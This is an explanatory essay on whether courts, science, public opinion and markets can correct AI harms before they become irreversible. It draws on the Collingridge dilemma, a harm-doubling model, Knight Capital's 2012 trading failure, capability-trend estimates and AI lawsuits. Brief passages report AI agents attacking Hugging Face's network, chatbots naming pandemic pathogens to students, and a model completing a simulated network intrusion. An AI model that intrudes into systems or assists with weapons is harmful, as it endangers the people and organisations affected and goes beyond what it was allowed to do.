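# Courts, Science, Public Opinion and Markets: Can They Correct AI Harms in Time?

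## What does it mean to correct a technology, and when is damage irreversible?

New technologies often do harm that nobody intended, and much of it comes to light only once people are using them. Injured people then sue. Scientists work out what is making people ill and come to agree on it. Voters get angry, and politicians notice. Investors sell their shares, customers go elsewhere, and insurers refuse cover. Each of these is a correction mechanism, a process by which a society notices that a technology does harm and stops, reduces or repairs it. Lawyers call these mechanisms ex post because they act after the harm, whereas permits, safety tests and standards are ex ante because they apply before anyone gets hurt.

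People disagree about how far we can rely on correcting harms from artificial intelligence (AI) after they occur. Some think this is mostly enough and that lawmakers step in too readily. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, takes this view. It accepts that early legislation is sometimes sensible but argues that the urge to legislate is more often stronger than the reasons justify. Others expect some AI harms to be irreversible by the time a court or a market reacts. The disagreement is partly about how long a correction takes and how long the damage stays repairable, and neither period means much without a defined start and end.

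### The five stages

Suppose a company sells a portable heater with a relay that sometimes sticks, so the heater doesn't switch itself off. The first step is detection, which means somebody has to notice that there are more fires than there should be. One burnt kitchen isn't enough, since kitchens burn for many reasons, but an insurance clerk who finds the same heater in nine claims has grounds for suspicion. The next step is attribution, or finding the cause. Engineers take the burnt heaters apart, rule out bad house wiring and trace the fault to one batch of relays. Then the company decides to recall the heaters with those relays, or a safety regulator decides for it. Enforcement follows, in which shops stop selling the heaters, the company writes to owners and the regulator checks that both have done so. The last step is repair, when owners get a new heater and the families with burnt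 kitchens get paid.

The response time of this correction runs from the start of the harm until the correction takes effect, which is when the dangerous heaters are out of people's homes. The recall announcement falls somewhere in the middle, and owners who never hear of it keep using their heaters.

The stages can overlap. A retail chain can stop selling the heater on suspicion while engineers are still investigating, and a judge can sometimes restrain a company before deciding the case (interim relief). But when each stage has to wait for the previous one, the delays add up.

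A heater is about as easy to correct as a technology gets, because it is one product from one maker and fires are hard to miss. With AI, the harm can be hard to detect in the first place. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which is about AI that runs robots and other machines, describes a warehouse where mobile robots take over the carrying while people go on picking and packing. Nobody has lost a job, so the employment statistics don't change, even though the work has changed and the hours and pay may have too. Liu acknowledges that general-purpose robots of this sort are mostly still in research, pilots or early commercial use. The example shows a gap in what governments measure, but it doesn't establish that unmeasured harm is already happening.

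Attribution may be harder still. The working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that AI harms often arise from interactions between a model, an institution's incentives and its users' habits, with effects that are late and indirect. In that case there is no single faulty part to find. Paz relies on the general theory of complex systems, which makes it plausible that attribution will sometimes fail but does not show how often.

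Under Liu's test, an institution has responded when it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, triggers a funded programme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. The test is good for excluding press releases but too generous for measuring response time, because a formal review can run for years while the harm continues.

### Four mechanisms, and the people who make the change

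A court can correct a harm only if an injured party sues and persuades a judge or jury. It can then order a named company to pay or to stop, and penalize it for refusing, which no other mechanism can do. *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* (2019) points out that judges get their information free because the litigants bring it to them. For that reason, the paper argues that courts are well suited to technologies whose danger is obvious, where the job is to weigh costs against benefits. It finds them less suited to harms that nobody could foresee when the technology appeared. This seems right, but the litigants still have to pay to gather the information.

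Scientists find patterns that no single victim could see, such as a disease that is slightly too common near a certain kind of factory. They have to collect data, publish, and convince one another until they reach scientific consensus, meaning that specialists treat a claim as settled and no longer argue over it in their research. Scientists can't force anyone to do anything, but courts and regulators often can't act until scientists have attributed a harm to its cause.

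Public opinion reacts to harm that people can see or imagine happening to them. It shifts most after a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that pushes an issue to the top of public and political attention. Journalists and campaigners then have to keep the issue there. Public opinion has power only through the threat that politicians will lose elections or companies will lose their good reputations.

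Markets react to financial news. If investors expect lawsuits or lost sales, they sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise capital. Customers can leave, and insurers can raise premiums or stop covering the company. But markets miss externalities, which are costs that fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers and so are not reflected in the price.

Science, public opinion and markets can create pressure to change a product, but someone with access to it has to make the change. That is usually the developer, sometimes because a regulator insists. Even a court order needs a defendant who carries it out. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, cite earlier work that describes insurers and campaign groups as "third parties" who can lend or withhold credibility from a technology that other people build.

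The distinction matters because strong pressure can fall on someone who is unable or unwilling to act on it. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay written when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, argues that the people with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in using it. Companies want to release stronger models, and most governments worry that strict rules will send the industry abroad. Liu adds that the company that controls an AI model may be several contracts removed from the warehouse where the model has its effects, so a complaint against the warehouse may not reach anyone who can change the model.

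### The Collingridge dilemma

Correcting a technology requires what *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, calls knowledge and control. Detection and attribution provide the knowledge of what the risk is and what causes it. Control means having the technical skill, administrative staff, legal authority and political support to act on that knowledge, and the three later stages depend on it. But knowledge and control tend to be available at different times.

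David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic account of why technologies are hard to correct in time in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 designers could have altered almost anything about it, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the problems were well known, but changing the car meant changing everything that had come to depend on it. Collingridge called this dependence entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that change also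 becomes politically harder, because by then many people make a living from the technology and will fight to keep it as it is.

Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he concentrated on how to keep technologies correctable later. He argued that decision-makers should prefer options whose mistakes show up quickly and cheaply and cost little to fix. As Genus and Stirling explain, he looked at high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, and found that long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure make a technology hard to correct. Big inflexible systems may be cheap to run if building them was the right decision, but they are slow and expensive to get out of if it was wrong.

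Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that how much of it is worth buying depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. In 1908 it was as impossible to price a system for monitoring air pollution as it was to foresee the pollution. Given this objection, I don't think Collingridge's advice works as a general rule. Croy's more modest proposal is better. Croy points out that knowledge comes by degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of a petrol car, and proposes that when little is known, at least some of the options under development should be easy to reverse.

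Regulation has also worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the strongest version of the dilemma, that control always fails, is plainly false. New technologies can carry familiar dangers. Engineers know what combustion gives off in any engine, so regulators could clean up cars even after millions of dirty ones were on the road. According to the article, nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the worst case of his dilemma, has done far less harm than people feared because a small number of competent operators built layers of precaution into the plants and their routines. The article warns, however, that a few decades may be too short to judge a risk of rare disasters.

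The hard cases in this history include technologies that caused harm in a new way, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer. Technologies with a wide range of uses are also hard cases, because the harm depends on what people decide to do with them. So are technologies whose name covers many different things. The article puts AI in this last group.

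### The pacing problem is something else

The dilemma is distinct from the pacing problem, the claim that law changes more slowly than technology, though writers often conflate the two. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, treats them as two descriptions of one issue of timing. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would have had no idea what to do about leaded petrol. Legislation can also lag for years after a harm is thoroughly understood, and better forecasting would not shorten that delay.

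*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book-length treatment of the pacing problem. In it, Marchant argues that lawmakers write statutes as if technology and society stood still, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. One of his examples is American air pollution law. Congress tied each area's requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating it.

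*Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018), a post on the Technology Liberation Front policy blog, challenges the popular slogan that technology changes exponentially and law incrementally. It argues that the worry rests partly on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by itself and acts on society from outside. That objection applies to the slogan but not to Marchant's ozone example, which is about careless drafting and would be a mistake on any theory of technology. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1* makes a more practical point. Regulators often wait on purpose, because many inventions fail and early rules tend to miss their target. Some of the gap between technology and law is therefore prudence. How much waiting is prudent depends on what happens to people in the meantime and whether it can be put right afterwards.

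### What counts as irreversible

Damage is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or would require unacceptable sacrifices, even after its cause is gone. The time to irreversibility runs from the start of a harm to the point after which correction can no longer restore what was lost. The optimistic history in *Social Control of Technological Risks* depends entirely on having enough time, because letting harm grow and catching up later works only if nature does not collapse suddenly in between. Three kinds of irreversibility leave different amounts of room for correction.

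Physical irreversibility is the plainest. Dead people stay dead, and so do extinct species.

Informational irreversibility comes from copying. Once someone has published a secret, no court can make its readers forget it. The same is true of the weights of an AI model, the long list of numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers can run. A company that has released its weights can delete its own copy, and a judge can order every known holder to do the same, but neither can reach copies they don't know about. Releasing weights may do no harm for years, or ever, but nobody can take them back after the first downloads, so the chance to undo the release can be gone before there is any harm to detect.

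Institutional irreversibility means that dependence on a technology has become too difficult or expensive to undo. Andrew Askland's introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues describes technologies that become "locked in", so tied up with other systems that changing them is difficult or impossible, and Paz names market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routine as the usual causes. This is the least absolute of the three kinds of irreversibility. Pearson (2016), in a presentation on high-carbon energy systems, says that lock-in can be overcome, though usually only through deliberate action by firms or governments. Dependence that looks permanent in one country may also be merely expensive to undo in another. Just Security's essay says that China broke up some of its technology companies between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value, and that Washington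 or Brussels would probably not have accepted such a loss. So when somebody calls an institutional harm irreversible, it is fair to ask what reversing it would require and who has refused to do it.

Damage can be irreversible even when a court compensates the victim. Suppose one of those heaters burns a child, who is left with scars for life, and the court awards the family a large sum. The money can replace the kitchen and make the child's life easier, which is well worth having, but it cannot undo the child's injury. Under the definition, that injury is irreversible however large the award.

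Nearly every serious accident is irreversible in this sense, from a scalded hand to the extinction of a species, so the term is more useful if we also ask what a late correction could still save. Each burn from a faulty heater is permanent, but a recall after the ninth fire prevents the tenth, and we can measure the harm from the delay by counting the victims. When the last breeding pair of a species dies, or an AI model's weights spread to thousands of strangers' computers, a single event takes everything that a correction could have protected. A later response can only punish somebody, pay for the loss, or prevent a similar one elsewhere.

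## How much time does a correction have?

A correction succeeds if it takes effect before the damage becomes irreversible. For stages that run one after another, that means:

detection + attribution + decision + enforcement < time to irreversibility

Repair isn't in the sum because it can usually wait until somebody has stopped the harm.

The time to irreversibility depends on how fast the harm grows. Some harms grow in proportion to their present size, because each copy or victim leads to more of them. A harm like that doubles at a regular interval, and its size after a time t is

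H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is its size at the start and d is the doubling time. If the damage becomes irreversible at K times its starting size, the deadline is d × log₂K, which is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings it takes to reach K.

### A harm that doubles every week

In an invented example, a fraud spreads as criminals copy it from one another. It doubles every week and becomes irreversible at 1,024 times its starting size. That takes ten doublings, so the deadline is day 70. Banks take 14 days to notice the fraud, investigators take another 30 to work out its cause, a regulator takes 60 more to decide what to do, and enforcement takes a further 7. The correction arrives on day 111, which is 41 days too late. By then the fraud is about 59,000 times its starting size.

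| What changes | Response time | Against the 70-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 111 days | 41 days late |
| Banks notice the fraud at once | 97 days | 27 days late |
| The regulator starts deliberating while investigators are still looking for the cause | 81 days | 11 days late |
| The regulator decides in 14 days | 65 days | 5 days early |

Instant detection fails because it saves only 14 days. The decision is the only stage that takes longer than 41 days, so it is the only one that could be shortened enough by itself to make the correction arrive in time. The regulator would have to finish in under 19 days. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a real case. In the first weeks of a project called Glasswing, the company's model Claude Mythos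 Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Patching flaws then replaced finding them as the slow part of cyber defence.

The five-day margin in the last row is small. If the fraud doubles every six days instead of seven, the deadline moves to day 60 and the 65-day correction fails too. Nobody is likely to know the doubling time that precisely while the harm is still spreading.

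Slowing the growth early helps a great deal. Suppose a court grants interim relief on day 14 that slows the fraud, so that it doubles every 14 days from then on. Two of the ten doublings have already happened, and the other eight now take 112 days, so the deadline moves to day 126 and the full correction on day 111 is in time. If the same order comes on day 44, once investigators have found the cause, the deadline moves only to day 96 and the correction is late again. A judge who waits for attribution before restraining anybody may therefore lose most of the benefit.

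By day 35, half the time has gone, but the harm is only 32 times its starting size, or 3% of the irreversible level. A regulator who judges urgency by the damage so far will see little reason to hurry.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

All of this can happen within a single morning. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The software was an ordinary automated order router, but the case is relevant to AI because it shows what happens to the stages of correction when a machine acts much faster than its operators.

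Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had filled an order, and nobody tested the function afterwards. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened, customers' orders reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled them. It made over 4 million trades from 212 small orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

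Knight could have detected the fault before it did any harm. From about 8:01, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but it was in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse by setting off Power Peg on those servers too.

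The SEC issued its order 441 days later. It could penalise Knight and require an outside consultant to review its controls, but it was too late to limit the loss. The law already covered this technology, and Knight was breaking a rule the SEC had adopted in 2010 that required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders.

Knight's response time was 45 minutes. The time to irreversibility was shorter because Knight generally couldn't take back a trade once an exchange had executed it, so losses became permanent with each trade. Only Knight or the exchanges could have acted quickly enough. The SEC found that Knight had no automatic control that blocked orders once the firm's total exposure passed a set limit. Such a control doesn't require attribution, because it stops orders whatever their cause.

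### A three-year lawsuit against a four-month doubling time

Courts take years to decide cases, and AI models change in the meantime. If a lawsuit takes three years and an AI capability doubles every four months, the capability doubles nine times before the judgment, a 512-fold increase.

The four-month figure comes from tests of how long a task AI models can finish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and times the people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, fitted a curve to METR's results at 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months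 if Mythos Preview is included. Anthropic's figure of "roughly every four months" also draws on METR's data, so the two figures don't confirm each other. AISI's own tests of hacking skills are better confirmation because they use different tasks. They gave a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026.

Small differences in the doubling time have a large effect over three years. The estimates also change when the tests change. METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks in January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the models were the same, but the new tasks lowered the scores of some older models and raised those of recent ones.

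| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over a three-year lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 23 times |
| METR, software tasks since 2023, old test | 165 days | 100 times |
| AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 200 times |
| METR, software tasks since 2023, new test | 131 days | 330 times |
| AISI's fit of METR's results since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 380 times |
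| Anthropic | About 4 months | 512 times |

Even the slowest rate in the table would be a problem for a court. If somebody sues over a model that can do one-hour tasks, at that rate the defendant will be selling models that can do 23-hour tasks by the time the judge rules. At the fastest rate, the models will be able to do 512-hour tasks, which is about three months of full-time work. An order that covers only the old model would correct very little, because hardly anyone would still be using it.

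Harm may not grow at the same rate, because the test tasks are much tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents interfere, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. He is right that nobody can infer harm from the graph, but his conclusion goes too far as a judgment of the pace of progress, since AISI found a similar pace with its own tasks.

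Records of work inside AI companies support him on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On METR's tests, Mythos Preview had already reached a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. The gap is large, though it isn't a clean measurement because the companies, models and tasks differ. Naam argues from similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter than the forecasts and that the gap is widening.

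Harm also requires an attacker with a motive and a vulnerable target. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but the network had no active defences and the attacker started inside it. AISI says the results don't show how models would fare against defended systems. Defenders can also use the same models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

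### Will the four-month trend last?

AISI calls its curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and there are reasons to expect it to bend either way. Progress has depended on rapid growth in compute, the computing power that companies use to build and run models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that time horizons grow in proportion to it:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

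Under this assumption, if compute growth halves, a four-month doubling time becomes eight months and the factor of 512 drops to 23. The paper uses OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030 and finds that a slowdown delays the longer and more demanding milestones most. Anthropic also says progress could level off because of shortages of chips and electricity, or a limit to what larger models can learn. It thinks this is unlikely because progress hasn't yet slowed in any capability it measures. That is weak evidence, since a curve can look exponential until shortly before it levels off.

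Progress on work that needs judgement may already have slowed, or may never have been as fast. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

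The trend could also speed up if AI does more of the research that produces better AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, explain that each doubling would then take less time than the last. They expect practical obstacles to flatten the curve eventually, but say that nobody knows when. There is some evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. A separate METR investigation, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that the company's models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

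Four months therefore fairly describes recent progress on tasks that a computer can check. Applying that figure to the three years of a lawsuit is an extrapolation, and the result could be wrong by a factor of twenty or more.

### Steady, sudden and hidden harm

The formula H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d) describes steady growth, so today's harm gives some idea of tomorrow's. Someone who measures the harm twice can estimate the doubling time and work out a deadline.

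A harm with a sudden threshold gives no such warning. Knight's defective Power Peg code sat on its servers for seven years without costing anything, then lost the company $460 million in one morning. Until then, there was no damage to measure. People can still detect the danger in such cases, as Knight's staff could have done from the 97 e-mails, but they have to correct it before the threshold is crossed.

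Hidden harm is already irreversible when somebody finds it. Suppose an intruder copies a hospital's patient records on day 1 and the hospital notices on day 30. Detection alone took longer than the time to irreversibility, so faster courts and regulators wouldn't prevent the harm. Closer monitoring or making the records harder to steal might help.

The table below applies these patterns to seven AI harms. Only two of the times are measurements, and the rest are order-of-magnitude guesses.

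| Harm | Case | Pattern | Time to irreversibility | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading errors | Knight Capital, 2012 | Sudden | Under 45 minutes | Measured |
| Network intrusion | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Often hidden | Hours to days | Guess |
| Fabricated media before a vote | Fake recording in Slovakia, 2023 | Sudden | About two days | Measured, from the election calendar |
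| Release of model weights | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Sudden | Hours after the first public download | Guess |
| Help with a biological weapon | Class exercise at MIT, 2023 | Hidden, then sudden | Days to weeks after a contagious pathogen gets out | Guess |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2025 | Steady | Months | Guess |
| Institutional dependence | Anthropic's use of Claude for coding, 2025 to 2026 | Steady | Years | Guess |

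The Slovak recording appeared two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. It purported to show the leader of a liberal party discussing how to rig the vote, and it spread during the pre-election period when Slovak law restricts campaign coverage. Polling day was a clear deadline for correcting it. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result.

Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta could still have changed its mind during that week. After the post, it probably had hours to recall the weights, though nobody counted the early copies.

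The biological case is the most speculative. In the MIT exercise, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and got the names of four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. To make a weapon, an attacker would still need materials, skill and probably many months. A correction could work during those months, but the attacker would be hiding. Once a contagious pathogen is released, the time left for a correction depends on how quickly it spreads and how soon doctors recognise it.

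The best evidence on emotional dependence is that many users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, less than fifteen months after its release. Strong attachments can therefore form within that time. We can't tell from the protests how many of those users would have been fine a month later, and "months" in the table is a guess about the minority who would not have been.

Institutional dependence is slower, but it has begun. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code it merged before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. One employee hadn't written any code in about five months. In a survey, OpenAI researchers said what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. Those are large sacrifices, but they are hypothetical,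 and both companies are unusually keen users of their own products. They could still go back to writing code by hand, and they can roughly estimate what they would lose by doing so. Going back gets harder as the people who remember how to write code by hand leave or fall out of practice.

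## How fast do courts act?

A civil lawsuit that goes to trial in a US federal court takes about three years. The trial itself may last less than a week. Most of the three years is spent deciding earlier questions, such as who may sue, in which court, and what evidence each side has to hand over.

### From an injury to a judgment

To sue, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued over an AI coding assistant, and in May 2023 a judge dismissed their privacy claims because they hadn't identified any sensitive information at stake. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) treats the ruling as typical of judges, who tend to dismiss privacy claims unless the injury is tangible. A court may therefore never hear a case about a harm that is small for each of a million people,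 even if the total harm is large.

The plaintiff then files a complaint stating what happened and which law the defendant broke. A plaintiff who files too late loses the case, so waiting for better evidence is risky. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a California jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had waited too long to challenge OpenAI's shift towards profit.

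The parties may also fight over which court should hear the case. Florida sued OpenAI in state court in June 2026 over the dangers of ChatGPT, and the case moved to federal court. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports that a federal judge returned it to state court in September, about three months after Florida sued.

Next, the defendant usually files a motion to dismiss, which argues that the plaintiff has no claim even if every allegation is true. Families and survivors of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 are suing OpenAI because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. In October 2026, OpenAI argued that it isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in November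 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Nineteen months after the shooting, the parties were still arguing about whether the law covers the claim.

If the case survives, discovery begins. Each side demands documents from the other and questions its witnesses under oath. This is often the longest stage, and also the one most useful to people outside the case, because a company may have to disclose things it would never publish.

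Then the parties wait for trial. On 25 August 2025, two of Musk's companies filed an antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI in Texas, and Infobae reports that the judge has set the trial for 15 March 2027. That is 567 days after the filing, and he expects the trial to last three or four days.

The loser can appeal, which often adds about a year, and judges can suspend the judgment in the meantime. Enforcement comes last. A defendant who owes money may have to sell assets, and one who disobeys an order risks fines for contempt of court.

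The three-year figure is a rough median from the Administrative Office of the US Courts' 2024 statistics, and it covers only the few civil cases that reached trial. Most civil cases are settled or dismissed, typically within about a year. In the county courts of England and Wales, the average wait in 2024 was just under a year for small claims and about a year and a half for larger ones, according to the Ministry of Justice. These averages are means rather than medians and leave out the biggest commercial cases, so comparing them with the US figure doesn't prove that English courts are twice as fast.

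All these figures start when somebody sues, but the response time of a correction starts with the harm.

### Why courts wait for science

A plaintiff who blames a product for an illness has to prove that the product can cause the illness and that it caused the plaintiff's own illness. Scientists usually have to establish the first point. Since the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1993, federal judges have had to exclude expert witnesses whose methods are unreliable, so one doctor's suspicion won't be enough.

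On the second point, the plaintiff must show that the product more likely than not caused the illness. Some courts turn this into arithmetic. If exposed people get a disease RR times as often as other people, the share of exposed patients who owe their disease to the exposure is roughly

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 people get a certain cancer without being exposed to a chemical, and that exposure raises the number to 3. The chemical then causes a third of the cancers among exposed people, but all the exposed patients lose in court if the rule is that each must show the chemical probably caused their cancer. If exposure raises the number to 5, the chemical causes 60% of the cancers, and all the exposed patients can win. Not all courts use this rule, and plaintiffs can bring other evidence, but someone usually has to count the cases first.

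Asbestos shows how long courts can take to act. It causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lung lining that usually appears 20 to 50 years after first exposure. In 1930 a British government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. Clarence Borel began installing insulation in Texas in 1936. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published evidence that insulation workers were dying of lung cancer far more often than other men. Borel sued the manufacturers in 1969 and died the following year. A jury found in his favour, and in 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict because the manufacturers had failed to warn him.

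By the time the court ruled, 37 years had passed since Borel first handled asbestos. The lawsuit took only four of those years, so even an immediate ruling would have come 33 years after his first exposure.

Along with the science, industry secrecy contributed to this delay. Letters disclosed in lawsuits in the 1970s showed that in the 1930s, asbestos executives had discussed how to keep the disease out of the press. Without legal discovery, the public might never have seen the letters.

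After Borel won, hundreds of thousands of others sued. US consumption of asbestos peaked in 1973 and fell by more than 90% over the next two decades, though new regulations were part of the reason. But Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1982, and by 1995 the trust that had taken over its debts to victims was paying them ten cents on the dollar.

Claims that an app or a chatbot damaged somebody's mental health raise a similar problem, because depression and anxiety have many causes. Copyright claims have mostly been slow even though showing that a company copied a book doesn't require epidemiological evidence.

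### The copyright and social media cases

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission. By May 2026, the court's record had more than 1,300 entries, according to *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026), an essay for the legal site Lawfare. The parties had fought over training data, the records of millions of users' conversations, and how to keep all of it confidential. After 29 months, the case still appeared far from a decision in the trial court.

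*Bartz v. Anthropic* went much faster. Three authors sued in August 2024 because Anthropic had trained its models on their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, which is copying that the law permits without the owner's consent. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, and the case covered about half a million works. Within three months of the ruling, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to retrain or withdraw any model.

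In the social media cases, young people, school districts and states accuse companies of designing their apps to be addictive. The first of the young people's cases to reach a jury ended in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The same month, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for harming children's mental health, Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. Morris adds that both companies plan to appeal the Los Angeles verdict and that about 9,800 personal injury cases are still pending.

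The largest change came from the states. Twenty-nine of them sued Meta in 2023, and their trial opened in August 2026. *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani) reports that a week later Meta settled with 48 states for up to $18 billion over ten years. Florida refused to join because its attorney general considered the terms too weak.

News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) reports that Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the lock, and stop offering them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check whether Meta has made these changes and whether they work.

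These are real changes to a product, but they took about three years of litigation, and the harm had started much earlier. One plaintiff, K.D.B. of Mississippi, says she joined most of the platforms at about nine and developed compulsive habits. She is now 18, so protections for minors come too late for her.

### Does delay change who wins?

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks that court delays change the outcome as well as postponing it. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawyers could already see that copyright would be a central question. Judges could have answered it while the industry was small. Instead, companies built their businesses on the assumption that training on copyrighted work is legal.

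Wilf-Townsend compares the pace of litigation with the growth of the AI industry. In the first months of 2026, the record in the *Times* case grew from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266. Over the first three months of that year, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. The fair use doctrine is loose enough for a judge to write a plausible opinion either way, and Wilf-Townsend expects few judges to choose the opinion that would wreck an industry that much of the economy now depends on. He also expects the Supreme Court to stay out for as long as it can.

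The bias doesn't always favour AI companies. He points out that a hospital supplier who can't tell whether it would be liable for an AI tool's mistakes may decide not to use the tool, so delay can also keep AI out of use.

The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a judge who was worried about the economy would probably write the same opinion as one who wasn't. *Bartz* is ambiguous. Only ten months after the authors sued, Alsup ruled that training was lawful, so the lawsuit's slowness can't explain his ruling. But the industry had already been growing for two and a half years by then, which may have influenced him.

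Another early case fits the theory better. Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal information, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence in 2020 for using its material to train a rival search tool. In February 2025 a judge rejected Ross's main fair use defence, and Ross appealed. By the time of the ruling Ross had been out of business for about four years, partly because of the cost of the lawsuit, so the judge did not have to consider the effect on a thriving company. But the case was unusual because Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters and its tool did not generate text.

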